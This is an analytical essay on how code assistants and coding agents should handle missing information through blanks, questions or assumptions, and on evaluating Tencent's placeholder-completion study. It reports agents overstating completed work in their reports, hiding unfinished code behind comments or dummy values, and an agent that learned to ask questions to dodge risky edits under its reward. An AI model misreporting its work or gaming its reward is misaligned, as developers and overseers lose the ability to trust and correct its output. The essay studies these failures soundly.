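Jackson and colleagues argue that an assistant should suggest nothing when there is not enough information to know what the user will do. This is too strict if only one part of a line is unknown. Suppose the best guess for the discount has a 20% chance of being correct, and developers accept the line only if the discount is correct. Suggesting nothing would then score higher under Tab's simplified reward, even though the assistant is 98% sure of the equals sign. Zhu and colleagues similarly object that methods that withhold the whole prediction disrupt the developer's workflow.

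The table compares the keystrokes needed for the discount and for the web address from the previous section. The counts are for an editor that moves the cursor between blanks and does not close quotation marks or brackets automatically.

| Response | `discount = 0.85` | Web address with two unknown parts |
|---|---|---|
| Show nothing | 15 | 52 |
| Stop before the first unknown part | 5 | 32 |
| Leave blanks | 5 | 18 |

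Stopping early takes more keystrokes than leaving blanks only for the web address. The assistant could make up the difference by offering a new suggestion after the developer types `applications` and another after `GET`. If both arrived instantly, the developer would again need only 18 keystrokes. The later suggestions could also use what the developer had typed, which a line written in advance cannot do. But the developer would have to wait for the model twice mid-line, and would not see at the start that the line would include a `methods` argument.

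A company that rewards its model only for acceptance may get too many suggestions that stop early. GitHub's *The road to better completions* explains that GitHub optimised the original Copilot for the highest possible acceptance rate, which could favour many short, simple suggestions. GitHub now also optimises for the number of accepted characters that stay in the code.

Silence is still better than a blank when the line is short. Suppose a developer types five keys a second and takes half a second to read a suggestion. A blank in the discount line saves ten keystrokes, or 2 seconds, so the suggestion is worth showing if the rest of the line has more than a 25% chance of being what the developer wants. For `x = 7`, a blank saves only three keystrokes, or 0.6 seconds, and the chance would have to be above 83%. (These speeds are illustrative and leave out the cost of breaking someone's concentration.)

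A list of alternatives takes longer to read than one suggestion, so it is worth showing mainly when the developer can't recall the answer but would recognise it, such as the name of a function in the project.

### Looking up what somebody has already written down

If the discount is in a settings file, the assistant should read the file. Time is the main obstacle for a completion at the cursor, since a suggestion is useless once the developer has typed the line. Agents have time to read the file, but they often start work too early. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied 20,574 real sessions and found 16,118 episodes in which a developer corrected an agent or objected to its work. In about 12% of these, the agent had misdiagnosed the project or the technical problem, most often (41% of misdiagnoses) because it acted before gathering enough information.

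Searching first can also save the developer from pointless questions. In *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), agents repaired software from shortened problem descriptions and could question a simulated user who had the full version. Some of their questions were about the intended behaviour, which only the user knew, but others were about which files to change, which the agents could have found in the code.

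The weaker models depended most on being given the file names. DeepSeek-v2 asked for them in 31% of tasks and solved 13% of those, compared with 5% of the rest. Claude Sonnet 4 asked in only 12% of tasks and solved 67% of them, compared with 61% of the rest. The models chose when to ask, so the tasks in each group may have differed in difficulty. Qwen 3 Coder did slightly worse when it had the file names. In its logs, it often searched the code again anyway and found the same files, so the names were of little use.

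An assistant can do this kind of research before the main work starts. *CodeScout* (2026) tested adding context to the problem description before an agent began. The added context raised the success rate for three models in three agent programs, and helped most when the model was less capable as an agent.

A search can also show an agent that it needs to ask a question. It might find 0.90 in an old test and 0.85 in a settings file, and only the shop can say which is current. In one experiment on database queries, Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 61% of the missing or conflicting information when it could explore the database, but 11% when it had only the task description.

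### How much a question helps

In that experiment, reported in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) removed or obscured three to five pieces of information in each task and gave the agent a tool for asking a simulated person questions. For instance, one query had to count "quick pit stops" in motor races, but the task didn't say how many seconds qualified as quick. Like the discount, that number was something a person had decided. The researchers kept only tasks that agents could almost never pass by guessing.

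In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) removed details from existing tasks, including code repairs, and then ran agents to see whether the missing details mattered. In 35 of the 100 code-repair variants, the agents reliably worked out the missing detail themselves. In 31 they always failed without it, and in the other 34 the results varied.

*SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses 100 tasks built from real jobs on the freelance site Upwork that had each paid at least $4,000. The agent received an incomplete request, could ask a simulated client unlimited questions, and then had to build the software without further help.

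| Benchmark and model | Success when it must assume | When it can ask | With full information |
|---|---|---|---|
| *SWE-Clar*, GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 75% |
| *SWE-Clar*, GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 71% |
| *LHAW* code repair, GPT-5.2 | 69% | 91% | 88% |
| *LHAW* code repair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 79% | 79% | 96% |
| *HiL-Bench* software, Claude Opus 4.6 | Near 0% | 9% | 69% |
| *HiL-Bench* software, GPT-5.4 | Near 0% | 1% | 67% |

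In the *LHAW* and *HiL-Bench* figures, a task counts as solved if at least one of three attempts succeeded. The last column covers the 75 original tasks, some of which had more than one incomplete variant. This is probably why GPT-5.2 appears to do better with questions than with full information.

*SWE-Clar* probably overstates the harm that assumptions usually do. Its tests run the finished program in a fixed way, so an agent that guesses the wrong command or file format can fail even if its software would have satisfied the client. Ordinary requests also leave out many details that don't matter. But when someone knows a necessary detail and hasn't written it down, the benchmarks consistently show that asking can make a very large difference.

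Getting answers to its questions does not always enable an agent to complete a job. In *SWE-Clar*, agents then incorrectly described between 2.8% and 6.4% of the initially hidden requirements that the client had fully explained, depending on the model. Even the best of the nine models, GPT-6 Astra, completed only 67 of the 100 jobs.

### Agents often fail to ask

The two *LHAW* rows differ mainly because GPT-5.2 asked a question in 81% of its attempts and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 11%. Gemini 3 Flash never asked. Claude was better at managing without the missing information, so some of its silence was justified, but it still scored well below its result on the fully specified tasks.

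In *HiL-Bench*, the agents asked some questions but missed most of the gaps. On the software tasks, no model asked about more than 36% of them. If an agent had a 36% chance of noticing each gap independently, it would notice all four in a typical task less than 2% of the time. Since every gap had to be resolved, success rates between 1% and 9% are about what one would expect. Depending on the model, between 43% and 74% of the questions did not concern any of the missing information.

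The agents in *Ambig-SWE* normally asked questions only when told to. When they had to ask, they solved up to 74% more tasks than they did without asking. Even when encouraged to ask, most models had trouble telling complete descriptions from incomplete ones, although Claude Sonnet 4 got this right 89% of the time.

Those models are from 2025 or earlier, and agents have since become much better at carrying out complete instructions. *SLR-Eval* (2026) notes that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, the set of repair tasks that *Ambig-SWE* adapted, had reached 97% by September 2026. But a high score does not show that an agent would notice a missing discount, because the tasks are presumed to have sound descriptions.

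Researchers also disagree about how well newer systems judge when to ask. *Ask or Assume?* (2026) describes its multi-agent system as well calibrated because it asks few questions on simple tasks and more on complex ones. *CONTRA* (2026) compares that approach with its own and finds that methods that let the model decide when to ask often miss necessary questions. Both findings can be right, because an agent may ask more questions on harder tasks and still miss the necessary ones.

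*ClarEval* (2026) gives an example of a good question. When a user asked for code to "organize" a list, GPT-5 Coder asked whether that meant sorting and, if so, in which order. Qwen2.5-Coder asked about the structure of the items and took three turns to reach the sorting order. CodeLlama-70B, an older model, asked nothing and sorted the list by ID in ascending order, which is the same kind of guess as `0.90`.

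Vague wording can be worse than leaving a detail out. Pu and colleagues found that phrases such as "the file" or "an appropriate color" often led agents to make confident wrong assumptions, whereas deleting the detail could make its absence easier to notice.

### When to assume and carry on

Every question interrupts someone, and the first few are usually the most valuable. Pu and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the same tasks with different descriptions of its user. Told that the user was a busy executive, the agent asked 124 questions and gained 16.7 percentage points in average progress on the tasks. It asked 266 questions and gained 25.6 points when told that the user was a supervisor waiting to help. The first 124 questions added about 0.13 points each, and the extra 142 added about 0.06 each.

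For details that are easy to change, an agent can state its assumption and continue. Suppose that answering a question takes the developer 2 minutes, including the interruption, and that reading a stated assumption takes 10 seconds. If a wrong assumption takes 20 minutes to undo, the agent should proceed only if it is more than about 91% sure. If it takes 1 minute to undo, proceeding saves time even when the assumption is wrong.

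This calculation works only if the developer reads the statement and notices the mistake. The developer can see a wrong button colour on the screen, but could miss an assumption about the discount in the fourth paragraph of a report while customers pay the wrong price. The agent should therefore ask about the discount or leave it blank, even though the figure takes seconds to change.

Assumptions that affect the whole design are also poor candidates for placeholders, because everything built on them may need to change. In the study by Tang and colleagues, the agent misread the developer's intention in 27% of the episodes, and in 44% of those the request had left out something important. One agent, asked to divide results into pages, built an endlessly scrolling list when the developer wanted links from page to page.

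The best time for such questions is near the start. Li and colleagues found that an average of 69% of the requirements missing from the initial request came up in the first quarter of the conversations behind their Upwork jobs. Someone who has just requested a job is also more likely to be at the keyboard than someone who requested it five hours ago.

Training an agent to ask more questions can go wrong. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes how Cursor's coding agent learned to ask clarifying questions to avoid risky edits, because the reward never penalised it for code it had not written. Cursor noticed this in its monitoring and changed the reward. Otherwise, the share of responses that edited any code would have fallen sharply. A model trained to leave placeholders could learn to avoid risk in the same way.

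### Missing code in chats and agents' work

In a chat, a model sometimes replaces part of its answer with a comment such as "rest of code here". Programmers call this lazy coding, and the makers of the coding tool Aider have built tests for it. The comment can be harmless if it stands for code that already exists and does not change. But a developer may paste the answer over the original function:

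```python
def checkout(cart, discount):
    # ... existing validation here ...
    return cart.total * discount
```

The original checks on the shopping cart are gone, but the program still runs because Python ignores comments. An agent that edits files directly can do the same damage without anyone pasting anything.

An incomplete function is a particular problem if the agent reports it as finished, because the developer may read only the report. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, checked 435 reports from real sessions against the agents' records and found that 37% contained at least one claim that the records contradicted or did not support. These claims include miscounted files and wrong technical explanations, so the share of reports that hid unfinished code must be smaller.

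They also examined 339 claims that a user had challenged and the agent had then admitted were wrong or unsupported. The most common kind, at 32%, overstated how complete the work was. In one case, the agent was asked to turn a text box into a drop-down menu. It changed one form, the program built successfully, and the agent reported that all the changes were in place. But the page had separate controls for adding and editing entries, and those still used text boxes.

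Developers took an average of about four more messages to deal with such a problem, and the agents' recorded working time averaged 13 minutes, counting only the cases that somebody noticed. Half of those cases took less than 6 minutes, so a few long ones raise the average.

Tang and colleagues found inaccurate reports in 23% of their episodes. The overall rate of problems per message fell between February 2025 and April 2026, but inaccurate reports made up a growing share of the problems. Agents were thus improving faster at writing code than at describing what they had done. Like the cases from Yang and colleagues, these data come from developers who spoke up, so they would miss an unfinished function that nobody opened.

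Agents that admit to unfinished work seem more reliable. *AgentSWE* (2026) checked agents' final reports on tasks in which they built or improved other agents. Nine reports contained claims that the evidence did not support, and all nine described the work as complete. The record contradicted none of the 21 reports in which agents admitted partial completion or failure. The numbers are small, but they suggest that a developer with limited time should first check reports of completed work.

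Software can do some of this checking. Yang and colleagues built a detector that compares each claim in a report with the agent's earlier actions. It found 87% of the unsupported claims, while the same model found 60% when simply asked to look for them. About 9% of the detector's alarms were false. *DecepEval* (2026) uses a more controlled test, which keeps a function's name and inputs but replaces its body with code that raises a "not implemented" error. The agent must then complete the task and report on it, and hidden tests check whether the function works.

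### Dummy values that run

Some stand-ins are useful. Programmers often test code with a mock, an imitation of a part such as a payment service, so that the test doesn't charge a real card. *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026) found that 36% of coding agents' test changes added mocks, compared with 26% of test changes by others. Adding mocks more often is not necessarily a fault, but testing with a mock gives less evidence that the code works than testing with the real system.

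Yang and colleagues describe an agent that had to fix a program that hung on startup. The agent rebuilt a plugin and tested it with a mock instead of the real program. The plugin passed in 19 milliseconds, and the agent assured the user that the program should start normally, but the program hung again when the user tried it.

The risk is greater when the dummy is in the product itself. An agent that needs a discount to test the checkout might write `discount = 0.90` as a temporary value. A permission check might return `True` for everyone until somebody writes the real rule. Both let the rest of the program run, which helps the agent test it but is dangerous if the code is still there when the shop goes live.

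Developers sometimes label such code themselves. *TODO* (2026) examines 81 comments in which programmers admitted to problems with AI-written code. Seventeen were about missing or unfinished functions and another 17 about missing tests, including a reminder to test code that Copilot had generated. Unlike the developers who wrote these comments, someone who relies on an agent's report may not know what is missing.

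### When an agent should leave a blank

An agent working overnight can finish the checkout without knowing the discount by making the program require it:

```python
# NEEDS A VALUE: share of the normal price that members pay
discount = float(os.environ["MEMBER_DISCOUNT"])
```

The second line reads the figure from the settings of the computer that runs the shop. If nobody has set it, Python stops with an error at that line. The tests can supply their own figure, so the agent can still check the arithmetic. Reading the figure when the program starts is safer than waiting until the first member's purchase, because the error then appears before any customer uses the shop.

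Passwords and access keys need the same treatment for a different reason. Even if the agent could find the payment service's key, it shouldn't copy that key into the code, where everyone with access to the project could read it. A dummy key is acceptable only if the payment service will reject it.

The model can write fluent legal text, such as the shop's refund terms, but someone responsible must approve it, because no test will detect a promise that the shop never meant to make. The agent can build the page and leave the wording blank, or supply a draft that customers cannot see until it is approved. The marker should name the person who must approve the wording, because the developer may have no more authority over the terms than the agent does.

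An agent can also leave a blank on purpose where it could write the code itself. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can leave `TODO(human)` markers for the user to replace with their own code. The usual comparison of effort does not apply here, because the user has asked to do the extra work in order to learn.

### Honest placeholders and concealed omissions

The examples above all leave something unfinished. Unlike a concealed omission, an honest placeholder cannot be mistaken for working code, marks the exact place where the missing part belongs, and appears in the agent's account of its work, for example as "Checkout works in tests; member discount not set, `pricing.py`, line 12".

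| What the agent leaves | Visible | Located | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| `discount = 0.90`, with a report that the checkout is finished | No | No | No |
| A `TODO` comment in one of 40 changed files, with no mention in the report | Yes | Yes | No |
| A report that "some values may need adjusting" | No | No | Vaguely |
| A required setting with a comment, listed in the report | Yes | Yes | Yes |

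A completion at the cursor meets the last condition almost automatically, because the developer sees the blank as it appears. An agent may change many files while nobody is watching, so it has to list its blanks. It should build that list by searching for the markers rather than from memory, since agents often misreport their own work.

A placeholder can be a poor response even when the agent discloses it. An agent that leaves ten functions blank and lists them all still has not done the job. If the agent could have written the code or found the answer in the project, the developer should get finished code.

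### Choosing a response

The table lists a choice for each common case. "At the keyboard" means that someone can respond now. How serious an error is depends on how long it would go unnoticed and how much harm it would do in that time.

| Who or what has the missing information | At the keyboard? | Cost of an unnoticed error | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| The surrounding code makes it clear | Either | Any | Write finished code |
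| A file or library | Yes, typing | Any | Look it up if there is time; otherwise leave a blank |
| A file or library | No | Any | Look it up |
| The developer, who knows it | Yes | Low | Guess if the guess is likely to be right or easy to fix; otherwise leave a blank |
| The developer, who knows it | Yes | High | Leave a blank, or stop early if nothing predictable follows |
| The developer, who would recognise it but cannot recall it | Yes | Low | Offer alternatives that exist in the project |
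| The developer, and the structure of the line is unclear too | Yes, typing | Any | Show nothing |
| The person who requested the work | Yes | High, or the whole design depends on it | Ask before starting |
| The person who requested the work | No | Low | State an assumption and proceed |
| The person who requested the work | No | High | Send a question, finish the other parts, and leave a reported blank that stops the program |
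| Someone else, such as a lawyer or the holder of a password | Either | High | Leave a reported blank that names who must fill it |

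## Testing whether placeholders reduce effort

Placeholders reduce effort if developers get the code they want with less work and without leaving more mistakes in it. Zhu and colleagues tested this offline by comparing the output of eleven models with code that developers had already written. They also tested it online by comparing an APC model with an ordinary one in use at Tencent. APC did better in both tests, but neither test isolates the effect of the placeholders. As of early December 2026, no other team appears to have published a replication or a critique.

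### The offline results

One offline test set is the 523 completions from the test of fixed cut-offs, all of which need a placeholder. Agreement between annotators who labelled the same examples was 0.80, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The other set is HumanEval Infilling, a public benchmark of short Python functions with one line missing (1,033 cases) or several (5,815). On this set, the model should write finished code.

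For the 523 cases, the estimated editing effort (again 1 minus edit similarity, here as a percentage) fell by between 19% and 50%, depending on the model. The table shows six of the eleven models.

| Model | Cost before training | Cost after | Reduction | Similarity on finished code, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B | 72.9 | 36.8 | 50% | 77.4 | 70.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 3B | 45.4 | 36.6 | 19% | 83.2 | 78.0 |
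| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 60.8 | 36.4 | 40% | 54.7 | 86.1 |
| CodeLlama 13B | 66.0 | 36.7 | 44% | 49.0 | 68.5 |
| StarCoder2 7B | 62.8 | 35.4 | 44% | 79.8 | 74.2 |
| StarCoder2 15B | 69.9 | 35.8 | 49% | 78.4 | 78.7 |

All eleven models finished training between 34.5 and 37.6, although they started between 45.4 and 72.9. The size of the reduction therefore depends mostly on how badly a model did before training. For example, the two smallest Qwen models ended up almost level, but one improved by 50% and the other by 19%.

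On finished code, five of the eleven models got worse, losing between 2.7 and 6.5 points of similarity and making fewer exact matches, while the other six improved. Zhu and colleagues still report no obvious loss of quality.

No model left any placeholders in HumanEval Infilling. This is encouraging, but its tidy textbook functions look very different from the code in Tencent's logs, and the models may have learned to leave placeholders only in code that resembles the logs. A stricter test would use logged suggestions that developers had kept unchanged, since any placeholder there would be unnecessary. The training data included 5,000 such examples, but neither test set contains any.

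The trained models were also far from perfect at placing blanks. Of the 523 cases, the 7B Qwen model left a placeholder in about 357 and guessed in the other 166. About 168 of the 357 (47%) matched the annotated answer exactly, and no model's exact-match rate was above 51%. Some mismatches would do little harm, such as `discount = 0.[blank]` where the annotated answer was `discount = [blank]`, but others may contain wrong code as well as a blank.

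### How much of the improvement came from placeholders

Zhu and colleagues also trained a version of the 7B Qwen model on developers' final code, without placeholders. This makes it possible to separate the effect of placeholders from that of training on Tencent's data.

| Training | Estimated cost | Change from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60.75 | – |
| Developers' final code, no placeholders | 39.29 | −21.46 |
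| The same kind of logs, with placeholders | 37.73 | −1.56 |
| Placeholders, then reinforcement learning | 36.38 | −1.35 |

About 88% of the 40% fall in estimated effort came before placeholders were involved. The complete APC method reduced estimated effort by only 7% compared with the model trained on finished code. Some of that 7% may have nothing to do with placeholders, because the model trained on finished code did not get the reinforcement learning stage. APC's reward accounts for very little of it, since using plain edit similarity as the reward gave an estimate of 37.02, only 0.64 higher.

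Ordinary training probably helped so much because the starting model was poor at filling gaps. It was the "instruct" version of Qwen2.5-Coder, which its developers had trained to follow instructions. *Lost in the Flow with Code Talkers* (2026) reports that it scored 61.86 on one gap-filling benchmark, compared with 70.95 for the version without instruction training.

In *From Output to Evaluation*, Ahmad, Majumdar and Ginsburg (2025) tested the same instruct model on HumanEval Infilling, then trained it on about a million gap-filling examples without placeholders, using no reinforcement learning. The table shows how often the completed function passed its tests in each team's experiment.

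| Experiment with the 7B instruct model | One missing line | Several missing lines |
|---|---|---|
| Ahmad and colleagues, before training | 47.1% | 22.4% |
| Ahmad and colleagues, after ordinary training | 91.6% | 67.4% |
| Zhu and colleagues, before training | 58.0% | 37.5% |
| Zhu and colleagues, after APC training | 83.2% | 59.6% |

Zhu and colleagues attribute their gain to a reward that teaches the model to abstain when uncertain and to be rigorous when it writes concrete code. But Ahmad and colleagues achieved a larger gain without teaching the model to abstain. The different starting scores suggest that the two teams ran the model slightly differently, so the exact difference between their gains is not very informative.

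Ahmad and colleagues also found that instruct models often write extra code past the end of the gap. Trimming it raised the one-line score only from 47.1% to 53.3%, so most failures had other causes. Extra code has a much larger effect on edit similarity, though. If a model correctly writes `discount = 0.85` and then adds 30 unwanted characters, the estimated editing effort is 50%, nearly four times that for the wrong line `discount = 0.90`. A code editor could hide many of these additions by cutting the suggestion off at the end of the line.

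### Why a wrong guess can score better than a blank

Some wrong guesses also score better than a blank on the cost measure, as they did in the test of fixed cut-offs. The next table uses `discount = 0.85` as the developer's final line, with costs from 0 to 1. The keystroke counts include the Tab to accept and assume that one shortcut deletes a whole name.

| Suggestion | Estimated cost | Keystrokes to finish |
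|---|---|---|
| `discount = 0.86` | 0.07 | 3 |
| `discount = 0.90` | 0.13 | 5 |
| `discount = ` and nothing more | 0.15 | 5 |
| `discount = [blank]` | 0.19 | 5 |
| `discount = MEMBER_RATE` | 0.41 | 6 |
| No suggestion | 1.00 | 15 |

Even stopping after the equals sign appears to take less effort than leaving a blank, because the final line does not contain the placeholder character. Dibia and colleagues used a different edit-similarity formula as a proxy for programmers' effort, and it widens the gap between the wrong figure (0.13) and the blank (0.27).

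The order reverses in favor of placeholders when the wrong text is longer. Suppose a developer wants the web address `/applications` with the request type `GET`, and the assistant guesses `/start_approval` and `POST`. The estimated effort is 0.21 for the guess and 0.19 for a version with two blanks. On this measure, placeholders therefore do better when they replace long mistakes, serious or not.

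The measure is biased against APC when values are short, so the 7% improvement could understate the benefit. However, it favours APC when values are long.

Counting keystrokes and cursor movements would come closer to measuring real effort than edit distance does, and the choice of measure can change a result considerably. In *Coeditor*, letting the tool suggest further edits after each change raised the estimated saving from 23.1% to 25.9% by standard edit distance, but from 19.2% to 28.6% by keystrokes. Editing time is even harder to estimate. *Assessing Human Editing Effort on LLM-Generated Texts via Compression-Based Edit Distance* (2024) found that traditional measures were poor at capturing how long people took to correct AI-written prose, and code may differ from prose.

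Evaluations of code recommender systems measure the suggested text more often than anything else. *Evaluating Code Recommender Systems* (2026), a review of the research, reports that 44% of the metrics in published evaluations concern the recommendation itself, 33% concern the developer and only 3% concern the work process.

### The live comparison at Tencent

The live test is stronger evidence because it recorded what developers did. It covers 1.2 million interactions with a model that wrote only concrete code and 600,000 with an APC model.

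| Average per interaction | Concrete only | APC | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editing actions | 4.89 | 3.06 | −37% |
| Reading and editing time | 3.28 s | 2.26 s | −31% |
| Length of suggestion | 11.05 tokens | 12.53 tokens | +13% |

The saving is about one second per interaction, or three and a half minutes a day for a developer with 200 interactions. It did not come from suggesting less code, since APC's suggestions were slightly longer. In their lay summary, Zhu and colleagues describe the saving as less time spent on mental review and typing, but edit logs do not record mental effort.

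Several details that would help to explain the difference are missing from the published account:

| Missing information | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| How developers came to use one model or the other | The groups may have differed in experience, language or type of project |
| The number of developers, and confidence intervals | A few heavy users could dominate the averages |
| How Tencent trained the concrete-only model | The APC model may simply have made better guesses |
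| Acceptance rates, and whether the averages include rejected suggestions | Less editing could mean that developers used fewer suggestions |
| The number of unfilled blanks | Less editing could mean unfinished code |
| Later defects | Faster editing could leave more errors in the program |

Zhu and colleagues call the comparison an A/B test, which normally implies random assignment, but they do not describe how they assigned people to groups. They also give the total number of interactions as 1.8 million in the main text but 1.6 million in an appendix.

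With this much data, chance is unlikely to explain a 31% difference unless very few developers took part. The number of developers matters because interactions by the same person tend to be alike. In *To Tab or Not to Tab* (2026), a study of how critically people use code completion, participants accepted an average of 18.4 suggestions, with a standard deviation of 30.9, so some accepted many times more than others.

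Better guesses are a more plausible explanation for part of the gain. In the offline tests, APC training raised the 7B Qwen model's exact-match rate on finished code from 24% to 51%. If the concrete-only model in the live test did not receive comparable training, developers in the APC group would have had less to correct even without placeholders.

Rejected suggestions could also distort the averages. Suppose half of all suggestions take 1 second to read and edit and the other half take 7, for an average of 4 seconds. If developers start rejecting half of the slow ones, and the average covers only accepted suggestions, it drops by 25% to 3 seconds, even though no suggestion has become quicker to use and developers have to write the rejected lines themselves.

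The average number of placeholders was higher in live use (1.34) than offline (1.16), although ordinary programming should include many lines that need no placeholder. Either the live model used placeholders much more often than expected, or the 600,000 interactions include only suggestions with placeholders. In the second case, the test compared suggestions that had placeholders with concrete suggestions of every kind.

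The count of editing actions is also surprisingly low. If developers filled every blank, 3.06 actions would leave only about 2.3 per blank, fewer than the four keystrokes needed to type `0.85`. The count may treat a typed value as one action, or developers may have rejected many suggestions or left blanks unfilled. Zhu and colleagues label the measure "Cursor Moves (Keystrokes + Edit)" without defining it further.

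### Why the averages do not give the cost ratio

The decision rule for placeholders depends on C_PC/C_HC, the effort of filling one blank divided by the effort of correcting one wrong guess. Zhu and colleagues estimate this ratio from the live averages. It is 2,255/3,280, or about 0.69, for time and 3.06/4.89, or about 0.63, for editing actions. They report a range of 0.62 to 0.68 and say this result turns their assumption that blanks take less effort into "a statistically proven fact".

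The averages measure something else. Let r be the time spent reading a suggestion. In the concrete group, developers correct w₁ wrong guesses per interaction on average. In the APC group, they fill b blanks and correct w₂ wrong guesses. The average times are then

- Concrete: r + w₁ × C_HC
- APC: r + b × C_PC + w₂ × C_HC

Dividing the second by the first gives C_PC/C_HC if reading takes no time, the APC model makes no wrong guesses, and the number of blanks developers fill in one group equals the number of errors they correct in the other. There is no reason to expect any of these conditions to hold.

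The published times could have arisen even if filling a blank takes as long as correcting a guess. Suppose reading takes 1 second and either fix takes 5, so the true ratio of filling time to correction time is 1. If developers in the concrete group make 0.456 corrections per interaction, their average time is 3.28 seconds. If developers in the APC group fill blanks or make corrections 0.251 times per interaction, their average is 2.26 seconds. The second average divided by the first is 0.69, although the entire difference comes from how often developers had something to fix.

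The real ratio may well be below 1, but this test does not establish it, so a team should not build the resulting thresholds of 0.32 to 0.38 into a product. To measure the ratio, a team could take places where the model is about to leave a blank, randomly show either the blank or the model's best guess, and record the guess when it is hidden. It could then compare the time developers take to fill a blank with the time they take to correct a guess, using only cases in which the guess differed from the final code. This comparison would miss wrong guesses that developers accepted without noticing, so someone would also have to check a sample of the final values.

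### What current industry measures would record

A company that already tracks the quality of its completions might hope to evaluate placeholders with the same figures. Most of these figures count how much code the assistant contributed:

- In *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot*, Microsoft counts accepted characters that are still in the file after 30 seconds and after 5 minutes.
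- *Smart Paste* (2025), on a Google tool that adapts pasted code, uses a 30-minute limit, after which 58% of the tool's characters survive, compared with 54% for Google's ordinary code completion.
- JetBrains's main measure in *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion* is the share of all the symbols written that came from completion.
- *Diff Diffusion* (2026), on a faster model for predicting edits, reports the number of characters the AI contributes after each user input, along with the acceptance rate and accepted lines per user.

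For the discount line, these measures would give roughly the following results:

| Measure | `0.90`, error unnoticed | `0.90`, corrected | Blank, filled with `0.85` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer accepted the suggestion | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Accepted characters still in the file | 15 | 13 | 11 |
| Share of symbols written by completion | 100% | 88% | 73% |

The wrong price that nobody notices scores highest, and the blank scores lowest. A company that switched on placeholders could therefore see its main figures fall even if developers worked faster and made fewer mistakes. That fall could decide whether the company keeps the feature, since significant drops in accepted suggestions or retained characters were common among the later candidate models that Microsoft did not release.

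Offline scores are not a reliable alternative to online tests. Microsoft compared offline and online results for 20 candidate models and found no statistically reliable relationship between any benchmark and developers' behaviour. On a benchmark derived from HumanEval, accuracy at filling several missing lines correlated only weakly with retained characters (between 0.07 and 0.36, where 1 is a perfect correlation).

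### A trial that isolates placeholders

A better trial would compare four versions of the assistant in the same editor:

| Group | Model | Response on the discount line |
|---|---|---|
| Placeholders on | APC model | `discount = [blank]` |
| Placeholders off | The same APC model, unable to choose the placeholder token | `discount = 0.90` |
| Early stop | The same APC model, cut off at the first blank | `discount =` |
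| Ordinary training | Same starting model and logs, trained on finished code | Its own best guess |

Comparing the first two groups shows what placeholders add to one particular model. This could overstate their benefit, because APC's training removes the answer wherever it inserts a blank, so the model gets little practice at guessing there. A fairer comparison is with the ordinary model, which should get the same amount of reinforcement learning. If APC does better than its own restricted version but not better than the ordinary model, the company should use the ordinary model. The early-stop group shows whether it is worth continuing after the uncertain part.

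All four groups need the same editor features because the way an editor displays suggestions can have a large effect on its own. In one of Microsoft's experiments, both groups had the same model, but one group's editor stopped ignored suggestions from reappearing in another form. Developers in that group dismissed 22% fewer suggestions. If only the APC group gets a new way of moving around the code with Tab, the trial's results will include the effect of that feature too.

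The company should randomly assign developers, not individual suggestions, to the groups. Someone who has just corrected two wrong guesses may read the next suggestion more carefully, whether it contains a guess or a placeholder. Suggestions also affect how often developers trigger new ones. JetBrains set a filter to block about 20% of completion requests, but completions generated per user fell by only 13.8%, because developers changed how they worked and created more opportunities for completion. For the same reason, JetBrains calculated statistical significance by resampling users.

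The rest of the procedure can follow *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot*. Microsoft assigned users to equal groups, checked that each group had received its intended share of users, and reported averages per user with 95% confidence intervals. Most of its experiments ran for at least seven days. A trial of placeholders should probably run for a month or more, since developers need time to get used to them and may later get tired of them.

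In the group with placeholders off, the software can still record where the model would have left its first placeholder. The company can then compare the groups at equivalent places instead of averaging over thousands of lines that placeholders don't affect. Later placeholders in the same suggestion are less comparable because the code before them differs between the two versions.

The trial should measure at least four outcomes:

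| Outcome | How to measure it |
|---|---|
| Time to settled code | Active time from the suggestion's appearance to the last change, once the line has stayed the same for 30 minutes; include rejected suggestions |
| Abandoned suggestions | Share that developers dismiss, ignore, or accept and then delete |
| Unfilled blanks | Share still in the file after five minutes, at the end of the day, and when the developer shares the code |
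| Later defects | Wrong values in a random sample that someone who knows the answers has checked, plus bug fixes over three months |

Measuring defects takes the most work because they are rare. Suppose wrong values survive in 1% of lines when the assistant guesses and in 0.5% when it leaves a blank. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, the company would need to check about 4,700 lines in each group, and more if many lines came from the same developers. A smaller laboratory study could help by including deliberately wrong suggestions, as *To Tab or Not to Tab* did. A company could not responsibly do that in its real products.

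The company should choose its main outcome before the trial starts. Microsoft's final model and editor changes reduced dismissals by 10%, but that result was no longer statistically significant after a correction for the 12 measures in the experiment. Microsoft had also tested 24 candidates, and choosing the best of many tends to exaggerate how much better it is. A team that tries several ways of placing placeholders should test the best one again on new users.

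Researchers also need to separate the results by whether the developer knew the correct value. After a small random share of suggestions, the editor could show a question about whether the developer already knew the value, recognised it on sight, looked it up or accepted it without knowing whether it was correct. The question should appear at equivalent places in every group, because showing it only after placeholders would slow down one group and prompt its members to check their work.

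Without this split, a useful placeholder could look like a failure. Suppose 90% of developers know the discount and save 2 seconds with a placeholder, while the other 10% spend an extra 60 seconds looking it up. Placeholders then add an average of 4.2 seconds per line. But some of the developers who looked up the discount would otherwise have accepted a wrong price. If each such error takes ten minutes to fix, placeholders save time when more than 7% of those lookups prevent one.
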